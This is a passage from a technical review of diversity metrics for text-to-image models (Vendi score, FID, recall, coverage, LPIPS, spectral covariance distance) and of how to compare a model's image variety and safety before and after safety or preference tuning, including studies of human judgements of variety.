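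where H is the entropy of the eigenvalues. If the list repeats a few completely dissimilar prompts with different seeds, this equals a weighted geometric mean of the Vendi scores for the single prompts. If every prompt appears once and none resembles another, both entropies equal log n and the score is 1 whatever the images look like. It is only informative when the list contains groups of similar prompts.

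### Recall and coverage

Recall and coverage both start from embeddings and draw spheres around them.

For recall, each generated image is the center of a sphere whose radius is the distance to the k-th nearest other generated image. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. For coverage, the spheres are centered on the reference images, and each radius is the distance to the k-th nearest other reference image. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated image. Stein and colleagues use k = 5 and 10,000 images, which they describe as standard.

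The method assumes that neighbouring images are close together, and this can fail for small sets. Suppose the reference set is 50 teacup images from the base model, half of them side views, and the tuned model's 50 images include only two side views. If k is 10, the tenth nearest neighbour of a tuned side view must be a view from above, because the tuned set has only one other side view. Its sphere is therefore large enough to include every side view in the reference set. Recall stays close to 100%, although the side view has almost disappeared. Coverage is less vulnerable because the reference images determine its spheres. If the two remaining side views look like typical ones from the base model, coverage is about 80%. This still understates the loss, because a single generated image is enough to cover a reference image.

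Stein and colleagues did not compute recall and coverage for individual ImageNet categories, because 100 images per category were too few for reliable nearest-neighbour estimates. Studies of text prompts often have even fewer images per prompt. Stein and colleagues also found that recall reflects more than diversity.

### Why FID cannot isolate diversity

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, summarises each image set by the mean and covariance of its features. The features come from Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which gives 2,048 numbers for each image. If μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the reference features, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated images, then

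FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} ).

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is large when the typical image has changed, and the second is large when the spread has changed. FID adds the two terms, so you can't tell from the total which one made it large.

With a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The table shows the results for three invented tuned models, with the base model's images as the reference.

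| Model | Mean of the feature | Standard deviation | FID from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tuned: same style, half the spread | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tuned: same style, wider spread | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Tuned: new style, same spread | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |

FID is the same for the model whose spread fell by half and the model whose spread grew by half. The model that kept its spread but changed its style has the worst FID.

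The guidance experiment by Stein and colleagues is a real example of the same problem. Strengthening the guidance raised the diffusion model's FID from 2.80 to 17.24, a rise that a reader might attribute entirely to lost variety. When they replaced Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a newer version of the DINO network, the strongly guided model still scored worse than the less strongly guided one, but it scored very well overall. They concluded that the distance computed with DINOv2 emphasizes quality more than diversity. With either network, a reader needs a separate diversity score to interpret the result.

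### Reference mismatch

The model with a new style and an unchanged spread is an example of what *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) calls reference mismatch, a term from earlier work on preference tuning. Suppose developers tune a model to paint its teacups in watercolour, and it keeps the base model's whole range of cups, viewpoints and tables. FID against the base model goes up because the watercolours have different features from the base model's photographs. Recall may drop towards zero because few of the photographs have features close to those of any watercolour. Both results look like a loss of variety, even though the range of cups, viewpoints and tables is the same.

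Jena and colleagues propose a measure that ignores such shifts, the spectral covariance distance. It compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, each of which is the variance of the features along one of the main directions in which the set varies. The calculation first rotates one set so that its main directions line up with those of the other, and then compares the variances in order of size:

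SCD = Σ_i (λ_i^{(1)} − λ_i^{(2)})².

A second version compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it measures relative changes instead of absolute ones. Neither version uses the means, so a change that only shifts the features doesn't add to the distance. With the single feature from the table, the eigenvalue is the variance, σ². In the first version, the restyled model's distance is 0 and the narrower model's is (4 − 1)² = 9, while FID ranks the two models in the opposite order.

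However, the wider model's distance is (4 − 9)² = 25. Because the differences are squared, gains and losses in spread both increase the distance, and a reader has to check the eigenvalues to tell which occurred. Because of the rotation, a tuned model that stopped varying the viewpoint but varied the background more by the same amount could have a distance of 0, although many users would call that a loss. The eigenvalues also carry no information about modes. Half of the images at −1 and half at +1 have the same variance as one smooth cloud around 0.

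The number of images also matters here. Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts, or 2,000 images per model, and used the 2,048 Inception features. The covariance matrix of 2,000 images has at most 1,999 eigenvalues above zero, so at least 49 of the 2,048 are zero and have no logarithm. The logarithmic version needs a rule for handling these zeros, and the result may depend on that rule. If a single covariance matrix covers all 40 prompts, much of the measured spread comes from differences between prompts.

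### Sample size, similarity function and embedding

A Vendi score can't exceed the number of images in the set, and it tends to rise as the set grows. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls when the sample gets larger. In their tests on three collections of real photographs, the scores were still clearly rising at 20,000 images, about the largest set for which the exact calculation is practical with their similarity function.

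The bias is noticeable even when there are only a few modes. If a model produces ten equally common and completely dissimilar modes, the true score is 10, but a sample of 50 images typically scores about 9.1 and a sample of 200 about 9.8. Comparing 50 images from the base model with 200 from the tuned one would therefore show a 7% gain even if both models were equally diverse.

Using the same number of images for both models removes this false gain but not all of the bias, because the shortfall is larger for the more varied model. Suppose the base model has 40 such modes and the tuned model has 10. With 50 images each, the scores are about 25.4 and 9.1, so a fourfold drop looks like a 2.8-fold drop. The base model still scores higher, as it should. Similarly, in the comparisons by Farnia and colleagues, real test images scored higher than generated ones at every sample size they tried. When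 both sets are small, the direction of a difference is more reliable than its size.

FID is also biased by sample size. The standard calculation uses 50,000 images from each source. To correct for the bias, one variant computes FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000 images and extrapolates to an infinite sample.

The similarity function can affect the score even more than the sample size does. A Gaussian similarity has the form exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and the user chooses σ. If the four images in Set B have embeddings 2/3 apart, they score 4.00 with σ = 0.2, which counts them as four separate pictures, but 1.24 with σ = 2, which counts them as nearly the same one. Farnia and colleagues used DINOv2 embeddings with σ = 35, and a score computed with any other setting is not comparable with theirs.

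The embedding determines which differences between images a diversity score can measure. Stein and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influence the Fréchet distance in each network. For photographs of faces, the most influential regions in Inception-V3 were typically outside the face. In CLIP they were the few main objects, while in DINOv2 they usually also included the structure of the whole image. An Inception-based score might therefore change little if a tuned model began to draw the same face every time. Image preparation also affects the score, and a different method of shrinking photographs changed one model's FID by 1.0.

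### The scores compared

| Score | Reference set needed | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | None | Higher means more diverse | Distant clusters can hide duplicates |
| Vendi score | None | Higher means more diverse | Depends on the number of images and the similarity function |
| Recall | Training data or base model's images | Higher means more of the reference reached | Isolated images get very large spheres, and a change of style lowers the score |
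| Coverage | Training data or base model's images | Higher means more of the reference reached | One image can cover a nearly lost mode, and a change of style lowers the score |
| FID | Training data or base model's images | Lower means closer to the reference | Mixes quality, style and variety |
| Spectral covariance distance | Base model's images | Lower means a more similar spread | Ignores which features vary and whether the spread grew or shrank |

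## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

Researchers use LPIPS to measure two different things, and tables usually label both "LPIPS". Pairwise LPIPS compares one model's images with each other, and it should stay high after tuning. Same-seed LPIPS is the average distance between the base model's image and the tuned model's image for the same prompt and seed, so it measures how much tuning changed the images. It should stay low for harmless prompts, because tuning a model to remove nudity shouldn't change how it draws a house.

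For an erased concept, a high same-seed LPIPS may count as success rather than unwanted change. If developers have removed a painter's style, the tuned model's response to a prompt that names the painter should look unlike the base model's.

| Score | Prompts | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise LPIPS | Harmless | No drop after tuning |
| Same-seed LPIPS | Harmless | Low |
| Same-seed LPIPS | Naming an erased concept | High |

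### The same score with opposite arrows

*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses LPIPS to measure variety, so it marks higher scores as better with an upward arrow. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) uses LPIPS to measure how much of the original picture survives, so it marks lower scores as better with a downward arrow.

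SP-Guard steers Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content during sampling without changing the model's weights. It isn't safety tuning, but measuring its effect raises the same problem. Yu and Moon compared images generated with and without steering on four sets of prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. The table gives their results for one set, I2P, and includes an earlier steering method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), at four strengths.

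| Method | Unsafe images | LPIPS from the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.2% | – |
| SLD, weak | 19.5% | 0.17 |
| SLD, medium | 15.3% | 0.34 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6% | 0.45 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 0.56 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 0.39 |

Each stronger SLD setting produces fewer unsafe images and a higher LPIPS. Some of that distance comes from damage to backgrounds and other harmless details, but some comes from the clothing the method was supposed to add. A method that did nothing would get a perfect score of 0. On harmless prompts, same-seed LPIPS would measure only unwanted changes, but Yu and Moon used FID and CLIPScore for those prompts.

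*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) lists LPIPS as a measure of image quality, with lower values as better. It reports a score of 0.05 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fits neither of the usual comparisons. Comparing the model with itself on the same seed would give 0, while even the very similar pair of images that Borse and colleagues showed scored 0.35. An LPIPS value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which two images it compares.

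### A worked example

Suppose the base model makes four images for a prompt, A, B, C and D, and any two of them are 0.6 apart. Tuned model 1 redraws each image in a new style, at a distance of 0.45 from the original, and any two of the new images are still 0.6 apart. Tuned model 2 returns image A for every seed. Its distances from the base model's images are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which also average 0.45. Tuned model 3 makes the same four images as the base model but from different seeds.

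| Model | Same-seed LPIPS | Pairwise LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tuned model 1: every image restyled | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Tuned model 2: always image A | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tuned model 3: same images, different seeds | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model 1 kept all of its variety and model 2 lost all of it, but their same-seed scores are identical. Model 3 has the highest same-seed score, although a user who generates many images would notice no difference from the base model.

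A very low same-seed score does rule out total collapse. The LPIPS formula gives a squared distance between two lists of features, and the point with the lowest average squared distance to a set is the set's centre. If a tuned model returns one image for all n seeds, its same-seed score therefore can't be lower than

D · (n − 1) / (2n),

where D is the base model's pairwise LPIPS. In the example the limit is 0.6 × 3/8 = 0.225. Partial collapse is still possible below it. If two of the four images merged into one halfway between them and the other two stayed the same, the same-seed score would be only 0.075.

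### Pixel differences as diversity scores

Choosing the right pairs of images is not enough if the measure responds to something other than variety. The study by Sun and colleagues shows how this can happen. Preference tuning usually includes a penalty for departing from the base model, and the standard choice is a formula called the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Sun and colleagues tested whether other penalties would give a better balance between human preference and variety. They derived their training loss from the goal of maximising

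E[r] − β · D_f, with D_f = E_ref[ f(p_θ / p_ref) ].

Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and p_θ and p_ref are the probabilities that the tuned and base models assign to the same generation path. E_ref is an average over the base model's output. The function f determines the penalty. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL divergence. Other functions give the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences, a family that lies between the two KL versions.

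The researchers tuned seven versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with the original on 400 prompts. Their diversity measures included three that engineers normally use to check how much compression or noise has damaged an image:

- RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.
- PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(Max / RMSE), where Max is the highest possible pixel value. It is lower for images that differ more.
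- SSIM combines comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

Sun and colleagues counted a larger difference between two generated images as more diversity, which reverses the usual reading. The results for the version with the standard penalty are mixed.

| Measure | Original | Tuned, reverse KL | Variety after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between images | 0.805 | 0.845 | Lower |
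| LPIPS | 0.297 | 0.291 | Slightly lower |
| PSNR | 37.75 | 36.40 | Higher |
| SSIM | 0.884 | 0.851 | Higher |

CLIP similarity rose in all seven versions, while LPIPS rose in four and fell in three. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main subjects became less varied but details and structures became richer.

Higher contrast could explain the second half of that conclusion just as well. Suppose tuning moves every pixel 17% further from mid-grey. The RMSE between any two images then also rises by 17%, and PSNR falls by 1.36 decibels, even if every cup, table and viewpoint stays the same. The drop in the table is 1.35 decibels. SSIM would fall too. Its structure term is

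s = (σ_xy + c) / (σ_x σ_y + c),

where σ_x and σ_y measure the contrast of the two images, σ_xy is their covariance and c is a constant. For unrelated images σ_xy is close to zero, so s is roughly c / (σ_x σ_y + c), which gets smaller as contrast increases. The study's two entropy measures, which rose as well, describe the spread of grey levels within single images. A model that produced one richly detailed picture every time would score well on them.

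Pixel differences also depend heavily on position. If a white cup fills 10% of a black frame, moving it to an empty part of the frame changes 20% of the pixels, for an RMSE of √0.20 = 0.45. Replacing it with a white rabbit of nearly the same outline might change 2% of the pixels, for an RMSE of √0.02 = 0.14. The moved cup has about three times the RMSE of the rabbit, even though it is still the same cup.

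The size of the numbers is another reason for doubt. A PSNR of 37.7 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.013, or about three grey levels out of 255. That is typical of mild compression, but two separate pictures differ far more. One possible explanation is that the software assumed pixel values up to 4,095, as some scientific cameras use. The same RMSE would then mean 54 grey levels, which is plausible for separate pictures. This would not change the order of the models by RMSE, but it would distort SSIM, because its constants depend on the assumed maximum. The metric definitions also don't specify whether the two images in a pair share a prompt.

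These pixel measures are therefore weak evidence that tuning increased any kind of variety. The rise in CLIP similarity is more credible because CLIP responds mostly to content. However, a polished style shared by all the tuned images could explain part of the rise.

### A protocol for the comparison

A fair test of within-prompt diversity could follow these steps:

1. Choose harmless, borderline and unsafe prompts in advance, and keep the three lists separate.
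2. Generate the same number of images per prompt with both models, using the same seeds, sampler, number of steps, guidance strength and resolution.
3. Count blank and refused images separately, and treat them in the same way for both models.
4. Score each prompt with pairwise LPIPS and at least one measure that responds more to content, such as DreamSim.
5. Subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's for each prompt, then average the differences and calculate an interval over prompts.
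6. Measure safety with many seeds per prompt and a detector that played no part in the tuning.
7. Compare different tuning methods at equal safety or equal reward.

**Generation settings.** Same-seed scores require both models to start from the same noise. Pairwise scores don't strictly need this, but it removes some of the random variation from the comparison. The resolution also has to match because it determines the size of the noise array. Saving the noise itself is safest, since the same seed can produce different noise on different hardware.

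The number of steps matters partly because developers often train a faster version of a generator. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies versions that need 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 to 100. Before any safety tuning, one such version produced more unsafe images than the model it came from and reached its final image within a few steps. Comparing a safety-tuned fast version with the original slow model would therefore mix the effects of the speed-up and the safety tuning. The correct base model is the fast version before safety tuning.

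Stein and colleagues' experiment showed that guidance strength can reduce variety by itself. If developers recommend a new guidance setting for the tuned model, a second comparison at the recommended settings shows what users will get.

Borderline prompts are legitimate requests for images close to the content that the tuning is meant to remove, such as "a Renaissance painting of Venus" or "a wounded soldier in a field hospital". Pooling them with ordinary prompts can hide a large loss of diversity. If pairwise LPIPS stays at 0.60 for 90 ordinary prompts but falls from 0.60 to 0.30 for 10 borderline ones, the overall average only drops to 0.57. For unsafe prompts, a loss of diversity may mean that the tuning worked.

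Some programs replace an image with a black square when a safety filter flags it, which can raise or lower a diversity score. Suppose four normal images are all 0.6 apart and a black square is 0.8 from any normal image. If one of the four turns black, the mean distance between pairs rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If three turn black, it falls to 0.40.

The simplest rule is to report the share of blank images separately and calculate diversity only from seeds for which both models produced a picture. The result then covers only those seeds, which may not be typical. A prompt with too few remaining pairs should be excluded from the diversity average for both models but still count in the refusal rate. If the filter is a separate program, researchers can also turn it off for both models to compare the effects of the weights alone.

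**Images per prompt.** Suppose a model has two equally common modes, with distance 1 between them and 0 within each. The true mean distance is 0.5. With four images, the measured mean is 0 one time in eight, because all four come from the same mode. With 20 images, it is between 0.44 and 0.53 about 96% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of prompts smooths out this noise, so a study of the overall change needs only a few images per prompt. Claims about single prompts need dozens, and so does the Vendi score.

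**Intervals over prompts.** With 50 images for each of 40 prompts, there are 49,000 pairs per model, but they are not 49,000 independent measurements. Pairs share images, and all pairs for one prompt share that prompt. The prompt is therefore the unit to count. If Δ_p is the change in diversity for prompt p, an approximate 95% interval for the average change over P prompts is

mean(Δ_p) ± 1.96 · s / √P,

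where s is the standard deviation of the changes.

The averages and standard deviations that Sun and colleagues report allow a rough version of this calculation. For the model tuned with the Jensen-Shannon penalty, LPIPS rose by 0.002, with an interval of about ±0.005, so the direction of the change is uncertain. CLIP similarity rose by 0.040, with an interval of about ±0.011. These intervals treat the two models' scores as independent. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt would probably narrow them, since prompts that allow a lot of variety before tuning are likely to do so afterward. The intervals also don't cover differences between training runs, so a claim about a tuning method, rather than one tuned model, requires several runs.

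### Comparing methods at equal safety or reward

A method that barely changes the model will usually preserve its variety, so a fair comparison needs methods that are about equally good at preventing unsafe images. In the I2P results above, the weakest SLD setting has a much lower LPIPS than SP-Guard, but it also leaves far more unsafe images. The strong SLD setting is a fairer comparison because 11.6% of its images are unsafe, close to SP-Guard's 11.2%. Its LPIPS is 0.45 and SP-Guard's is 0.39, which means SP-Guard changes the pictures less for about the same level of safety.

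Two methods can't always be matched at the same level of safety. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts built to defeat safety measures, SP-Guard produced 25.5% unsafe images, while the safest SLD setting produced 33.8%. Yu and Moon also varied SP-Guard's maximum strength and plotted safety against LPIPS. A curve like this lets readers compare two methods at any level of safety that both reach.

For reward and preference tuning, the equivalent is to save the model at several points during training and plot diversity against reward. Sun and colleagues got their highest LPIPS on the 400 prompts, 0.311, with the α-divergence penalty at α = 0.6. That version also had the lowest score of the seven tuned versions on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preference. It scored 0.49, compared with 0.63 for the Jensen-Shannon penalty and 0.17 for the original model. With only one point per method, the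 comparison can't show whether the α = 0.6 penalty preserves variety better or just allowed less improvement in reward.

### Why safety scores also need many seeds

Matching models at equal safety only works if the safety score is reliable, and a score from a single seed can be misleading. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested generators after concept erasure. They took prompts for which the benchmark's fixed seed gave a clean image and changed only the starting noise, without searching for especially harmful noise. The erased concept came back in up to 55% of the images, depending on the erasure method. In a count of 4,000 images, nearly 1,000 still contained it.

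After erasure training, an unwanted concept may still appear from some starting noise, a problem called "probabilistic forgetting." One explanation is that training samples this noise at random, so many updates go to noise that already didn't produce the concept. Developers can't just train for longer, because each update risks damaging other content.

The proposed remedy is to generate an image from each starting noise, have a classifier estimate the probability A_i that it contains the concept, and weight the training loss by

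w_i = A_i / mean(A).

If four starting points have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Nearly all the training then goes to the first starting point. For nudity, this reduced how often the concept came back by an average of 67% across four erasure methods.

The number of seeds required depends on the claim. If a prompt produces unsafe images from a share q of all seeds, the chance that k random seeds all produce clean images is (1 − q)^k. For q = 25%, one seed produces a clean image 75% of the time, but ten seeds all produce clean images less than 6% of the time. If all twenty images in a sample are clean, the unsafe rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images, all clean.

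One random seed per prompt can give a fair estimate of the average unsafe rate if the list of prompts is long and the developers haven't adjusted their method to those seeds. But it doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose model X always produces unsafe images for 10% of prompts and never for the rest, while model Y produces them 10% of the time for every prompt. With one image per prompt, both score about 10%. After ten images per prompt, model X has produced at least one unsafe image for 10% of prompts, and model Y for about 65%.

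Han and Lee use one image per prompt for their main safety rate. They also estimate the highest unsafe score in random batches of 25 images from the whole test, which represents a user who tries 25 prompts, not one who repeats the same prompt 25 times. Their method was trained on the scores of two safety detectors, so they also tested it with a third, Q16, which had no role in training. This is a useful control because a method could score well on the detectors used in its training without making the images safer.

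### Access to both models

Outsiders can run this comparison only if they have both versions of the model. This is often possible with Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download the weights, tune them and keep the original. But the published model may already have been tuned, in which case the comparison measures only the effect of the latest round.

Outsiders can use only the finished version of many commercial generators, so they can't measure how varied the images were before safety tuning. The service may also rewrite prompts, hide the seed or filter the output, and any of these can affect the measured variety of the finished version. An older public version is a poor substitute for the base model, since it may differ in more than the tuning. In these cases, only the developer can run the comparison or give outside researchers access to the earlier model.

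## How well the scores match human judgements of variety

Even if a careful comparison shows that a tuned model's diversity score fell, people may not find its pictures less varied. To find out, researchers have to show them sets of images. Albuquerque and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this on a large scale. They first checked whether people can reliably judge the variety of a set.

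### Judging variety by eye

For this check the researchers needed sets whose variety they knew in advance. They chose ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and their colour, and used the generator Imagen 3 to make three sets of eight images for each pair. The flower sets were:

- roses in eight colours;
- eight kinds of flower, all red;
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour.

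Expert annotators saw two sets side by side and chose the more diverse one, called them equal, or said they couldn't answer. Judged by colour, the all-red set is the least diverse of the three, and the other two are equal. (One sentence in the paper names a different pair as equal, but it contradicts the sentence before it and is presumably a slip.)

When the question named no attribute, the annotators gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight. Random choice among "left", "right" and "equal" would give 33%. When the question named the attribute, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight.

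The low figures don't show that people can't recognise variety, because the researchers marked the annotators against a criterion that the question had left out. Without a named attribute, there was no agreed right answer. Someone who cares more about shape than colour, for example, would rightly judge eight kinds of red flower to be more varied than eight roses.

Sets of eight remained difficult to compare even with the attribute named, so the researchers added a counting step. Before comparing the sets, annotators wrote down how many different values of the attribute they saw in each, such as five colours on the left and three on the right. This raised accuracy for sets of eight from 53.3% to 77.9%. The final answers correlated closely with the counts (0.88).

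The counts also revealed a fault in the test set. Every annotator counted only three or four kinds of chair in one set that was meant to be diverse. The prompts had asked for different materials, but several of the chairs looked alike, so the expected answer was probably wrong.

### Five generators compared

For the main study, a language model proposed everyday concepts and an attribute for each, such as the colour of an apple or the material of a coffee cup. The researchers removed five ambiguous pairs, which left 86. None of the pairs involved people, so the study did not measure the range of faces or ethnicities that a generator draws.

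The researchers compared Google's Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 with DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, from which they drew ten random sets of eight. Twenty annotators produced 24,591 annotations, including the pilot. Five annotators for every planned comparison would have required 43,000 annotations, so the study can't have covered the whole design. Agreement among the annotators was high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

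To compare two generators, the researchers took the most common answer for each concept and counted how many concepts each generator won. They then tested whether the split could be due to chance. If there are no ties, a generator must win 53 of 86 concepts (62%), or 18 of 24 (75%), for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and no other generator significantly beat either of them. The results stayed the same when the researchers randomly removed 12 concepts, but 24 concepts were too few to separate Imagen 3 from Imagen 2.5. A before-and-after study with 24 prompts could therefore miss a difference as large as the one between these two versions.

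### Agreement between the Vendi score and people

The researchers used the annotations to test the Vendi score, which is the effective number of distinct images in a set. They counted the score as correct if it was higher for the set that people had called more diverse. They left out pairs of sets that people had called equally diverse, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

With a suitable embedding, the Vendi score matched human judgements about 65% of the time, and the choice of embedding made little difference. Accuracy rose to about 80% when the researchers kept only the comparisons in which the annotators' counts differed by more than four, such as seven colours in one set and two in the other. These comparisons made up about 24% of the data.

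The Vendi score was worse at recognising sets that people considered equally diverse. Albuquerque and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random pair of sets judged equally diverse has a smaller gap in score than a random pair judged unequal. A perfect measure would reach 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every embedding, so a small gap in the Vendi score is very weak evidence about whether people would notice a difference.

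The results also depended on what else varied in the pictures. Inception features did poorly on the ten test concepts but were among the best on the generators' ordinary output. The researchers attribute this to the fact that when ordinary output lacks diversity, the images are usually nearly identical, which Inception features detect well. In the test sets, irrelevant details often varied, such as the background behind the same animal. An Inception-based score is therefore better suited to detecting total collapse than a loss of variety in one attribute.

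Some embeddings combine an image with a written question, but asking about the attribute being measured gave no consistent advantage over asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The researchers concluded that these embeddings depend mostly on the image. A more promising approach was to give both sets of images to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that processes text and images, and instruct it to count the values of the attribute. It matched the expected answers more often than the human annotators did, but the comparison covered only the ten test concepts.

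The scores were more reliable for comparing whole generators than for comparing single sets. With the three embeddings the researchers examined most closely, the Vendi score never reversed a significant human result, although it sometimes showed a difference where people had found none. Averaging over prompts partly explains the greater reliability. Suppose a score is right 65% of the time on each prompt, the errors are independent, and one model is truly more diverse on every prompt. A majority over 11 prompts is right 85% of the time, and a majority over 101 prompts is right more than 99.9% of the time.

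Tuning can easily break the assumption that errors are independent across prompts. If it gives every picture the same soft lighting, the score may fall for all 101 prompts while the objects stay as varied as before. Adding more prompts would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because they would share the same error.

### Evidence on LPIPS

The DeepMind study did not test LPIPS or DreamSim. The evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement comes mainly from distorted copies of small image patches, and the evidence from separate pictures is less favourable. In the odd-one-out test by Wang and colleagues, LPIPS closed a little over a third of the gap between chance and the rate at which people agree with each other, and DreamSim closed about half.

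Those images were also more varied than a typical set from one prompt. Wang and colleagues first considered sampling each group of three from a single prompt but found that this often gave too little variation, so they had a language model rewrite the prompt for each image. The test therefore doesn't show how LPIPS handles the smaller differences that come from changing only the seed. *CLPIPS* (2026), which proposes a personalised similarity measure, cites a study of people regenerating images with prompts, in which existing measures agreed only moderately with human rankings of similarity.

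None of these experiments asked people to compare the variety of whole sets, so their results don't directly apply to that judgement. Pairwise LPIPS averages over many pairs, so random errors partly cancel out and the average may be more accurate than any single distance. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as LPIPS's sensitivity to position. A large drop in pairwise LPIPS probably reflects a visible change, but it is weak evidence about which attribute lost variety. A drop of 0.01 or 0.02 may not be visible at all.

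### Consequences for before-and-after claims

A claim that a tuned model is less diverse is incomplete until it names an attribute, and people disagree about which attributes matter. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed users pictures of people sitting at a table with laptops and books and asked what they would like to vary. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted a range of ethnicities. A tuned model could therefore be less diverse by one user's standard but not by the others'.

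A researcher could choose a few attributes per prompt in advance, show people eight images from each model and ask them to count the different values of each attribute. Readers can understand the results, such as an average of five cup colours before tuning and three after.

Counting distinct values ignores how common each one is. In the teacup example from the first section, about a third of the tuned model's sets of eight would still include a side view, usually in just one image. An annotator who only counts views would rate those sets as varied as the base model's. Recording how many images show each view would avoid this.

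### Noise, artefacts and off-prompt images

Albuquerque and colleagues point out that a generator can achieve high diversity by producing random noise, since no two noisy images are alike, so they also checked how well the images matched their prompts. Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all averaged 0.9591 out of 1 on Gecko, an automatic measure of prompt match. The extra variety that annotators saw in Imagen 3 was therefore unlikely to come from images that didn't match the prompt.

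Real images can have the same problem in a milder form. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for a "jebena, from Ethiopia", a type of pottery. The results were diverse but didn't look like pottery. A score that uses only the distances between images would count this as variety.

Errors in the base model's images can make tuning appear to reduce variety when it hasn't. Suppose the base model makes ten images for a prompt. Eight are good and all 0.5 apart, while two are badly distorted and 0.8 from every other image. The mean pairwise distance is 0.61. If tuning removes the distortions and produces ten good images, all 0.5 apart, the score falls by 18%, although the good images are as varied as before and there are more of them.

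As with blank images, researchers can exclude images that fail a test of quality and prompt match from the diversity score and report their share separately. However, the test may reject unusual but correct pictures.

### Variation in the wrong attribute

Changes in layout or background can affect a diversity score more than the changes a user cares about. Rege and colleagues note that similarity measures often favour consistent texture and layout over shared meaning. Cuisine varies so much within any one country that a Vendi score for the broad category "food" is also hard to interpret, so they recommend comparing narrower categories such as dumplings.

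T-DIG, the system that Khanuja and colleagues built, shows how far general scores and human ratings can diverge. A user enters a prompt and describes in words what should vary. A language model then writes several versions of the prompt that differ in that respect, and an unchanged image generator draws them. The researchers trained the language model with a reward based on the text-steered similarity measure by Wang and colleagues. For K images with Vendi score VS, calculated from similarities in the requested respect, the diversity reward is

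D = (VS − 1) / (K − 1),

which is 0 if the images are identical in that respect and 1 if they have nothing in common. With four images, a score of 0.2 means an effective number of 1.6 distinct images.

The researchers collected 405 requests from users and had other people rate sets of four images from 1 to 10 for how much they varied in the requested respect. They compared T-DIG with several alternatives:

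- New seeds: run the original prompt four times.
- Group selection: make 128 candidates and keep the four that best combine prompt match with distance from each other.
- CADS: add noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling.
- Untrained T-DIG: use the same language model without the extra training.

The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and use the same 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the range of average ratings across four generators.

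| Method | DINO | DreamSim | Requested respect | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 0.343 | 0.315 | 0.202 | 2.4–3.9 |
| Group selection | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.253 | 3.2–5.1 |
| CADS | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.284 | 3.9–5.1 |
| Untrained T-DIG | 0.419 | 0.379 | 0.283 | 5.6–6.9 |
| Trained T-DIG | 0.537 | 0.473 | 0.357 | 7.4–8.3 |

CADS scores higher than untrained T-DIG on both general measures of variety, but people rated CADS lower. Much of the variety CADS adds was not requested. The score for the requested kind of variety is closer to people's ratings, but the two methods tie on it even though people saw a clear gap between them.

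The raters judged something narrower than what DINO and DreamSim measure, so this result isn't quite a failure of either measure. The ratings are also limited evidence. Each screen showed trained T-DIG next to one alternative, so nobody compared CADS directly with the untrained version. About 100 requests per generator were split among four alternatives, so each comparison on a single generator used only about 25.

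### Faces in group pictures

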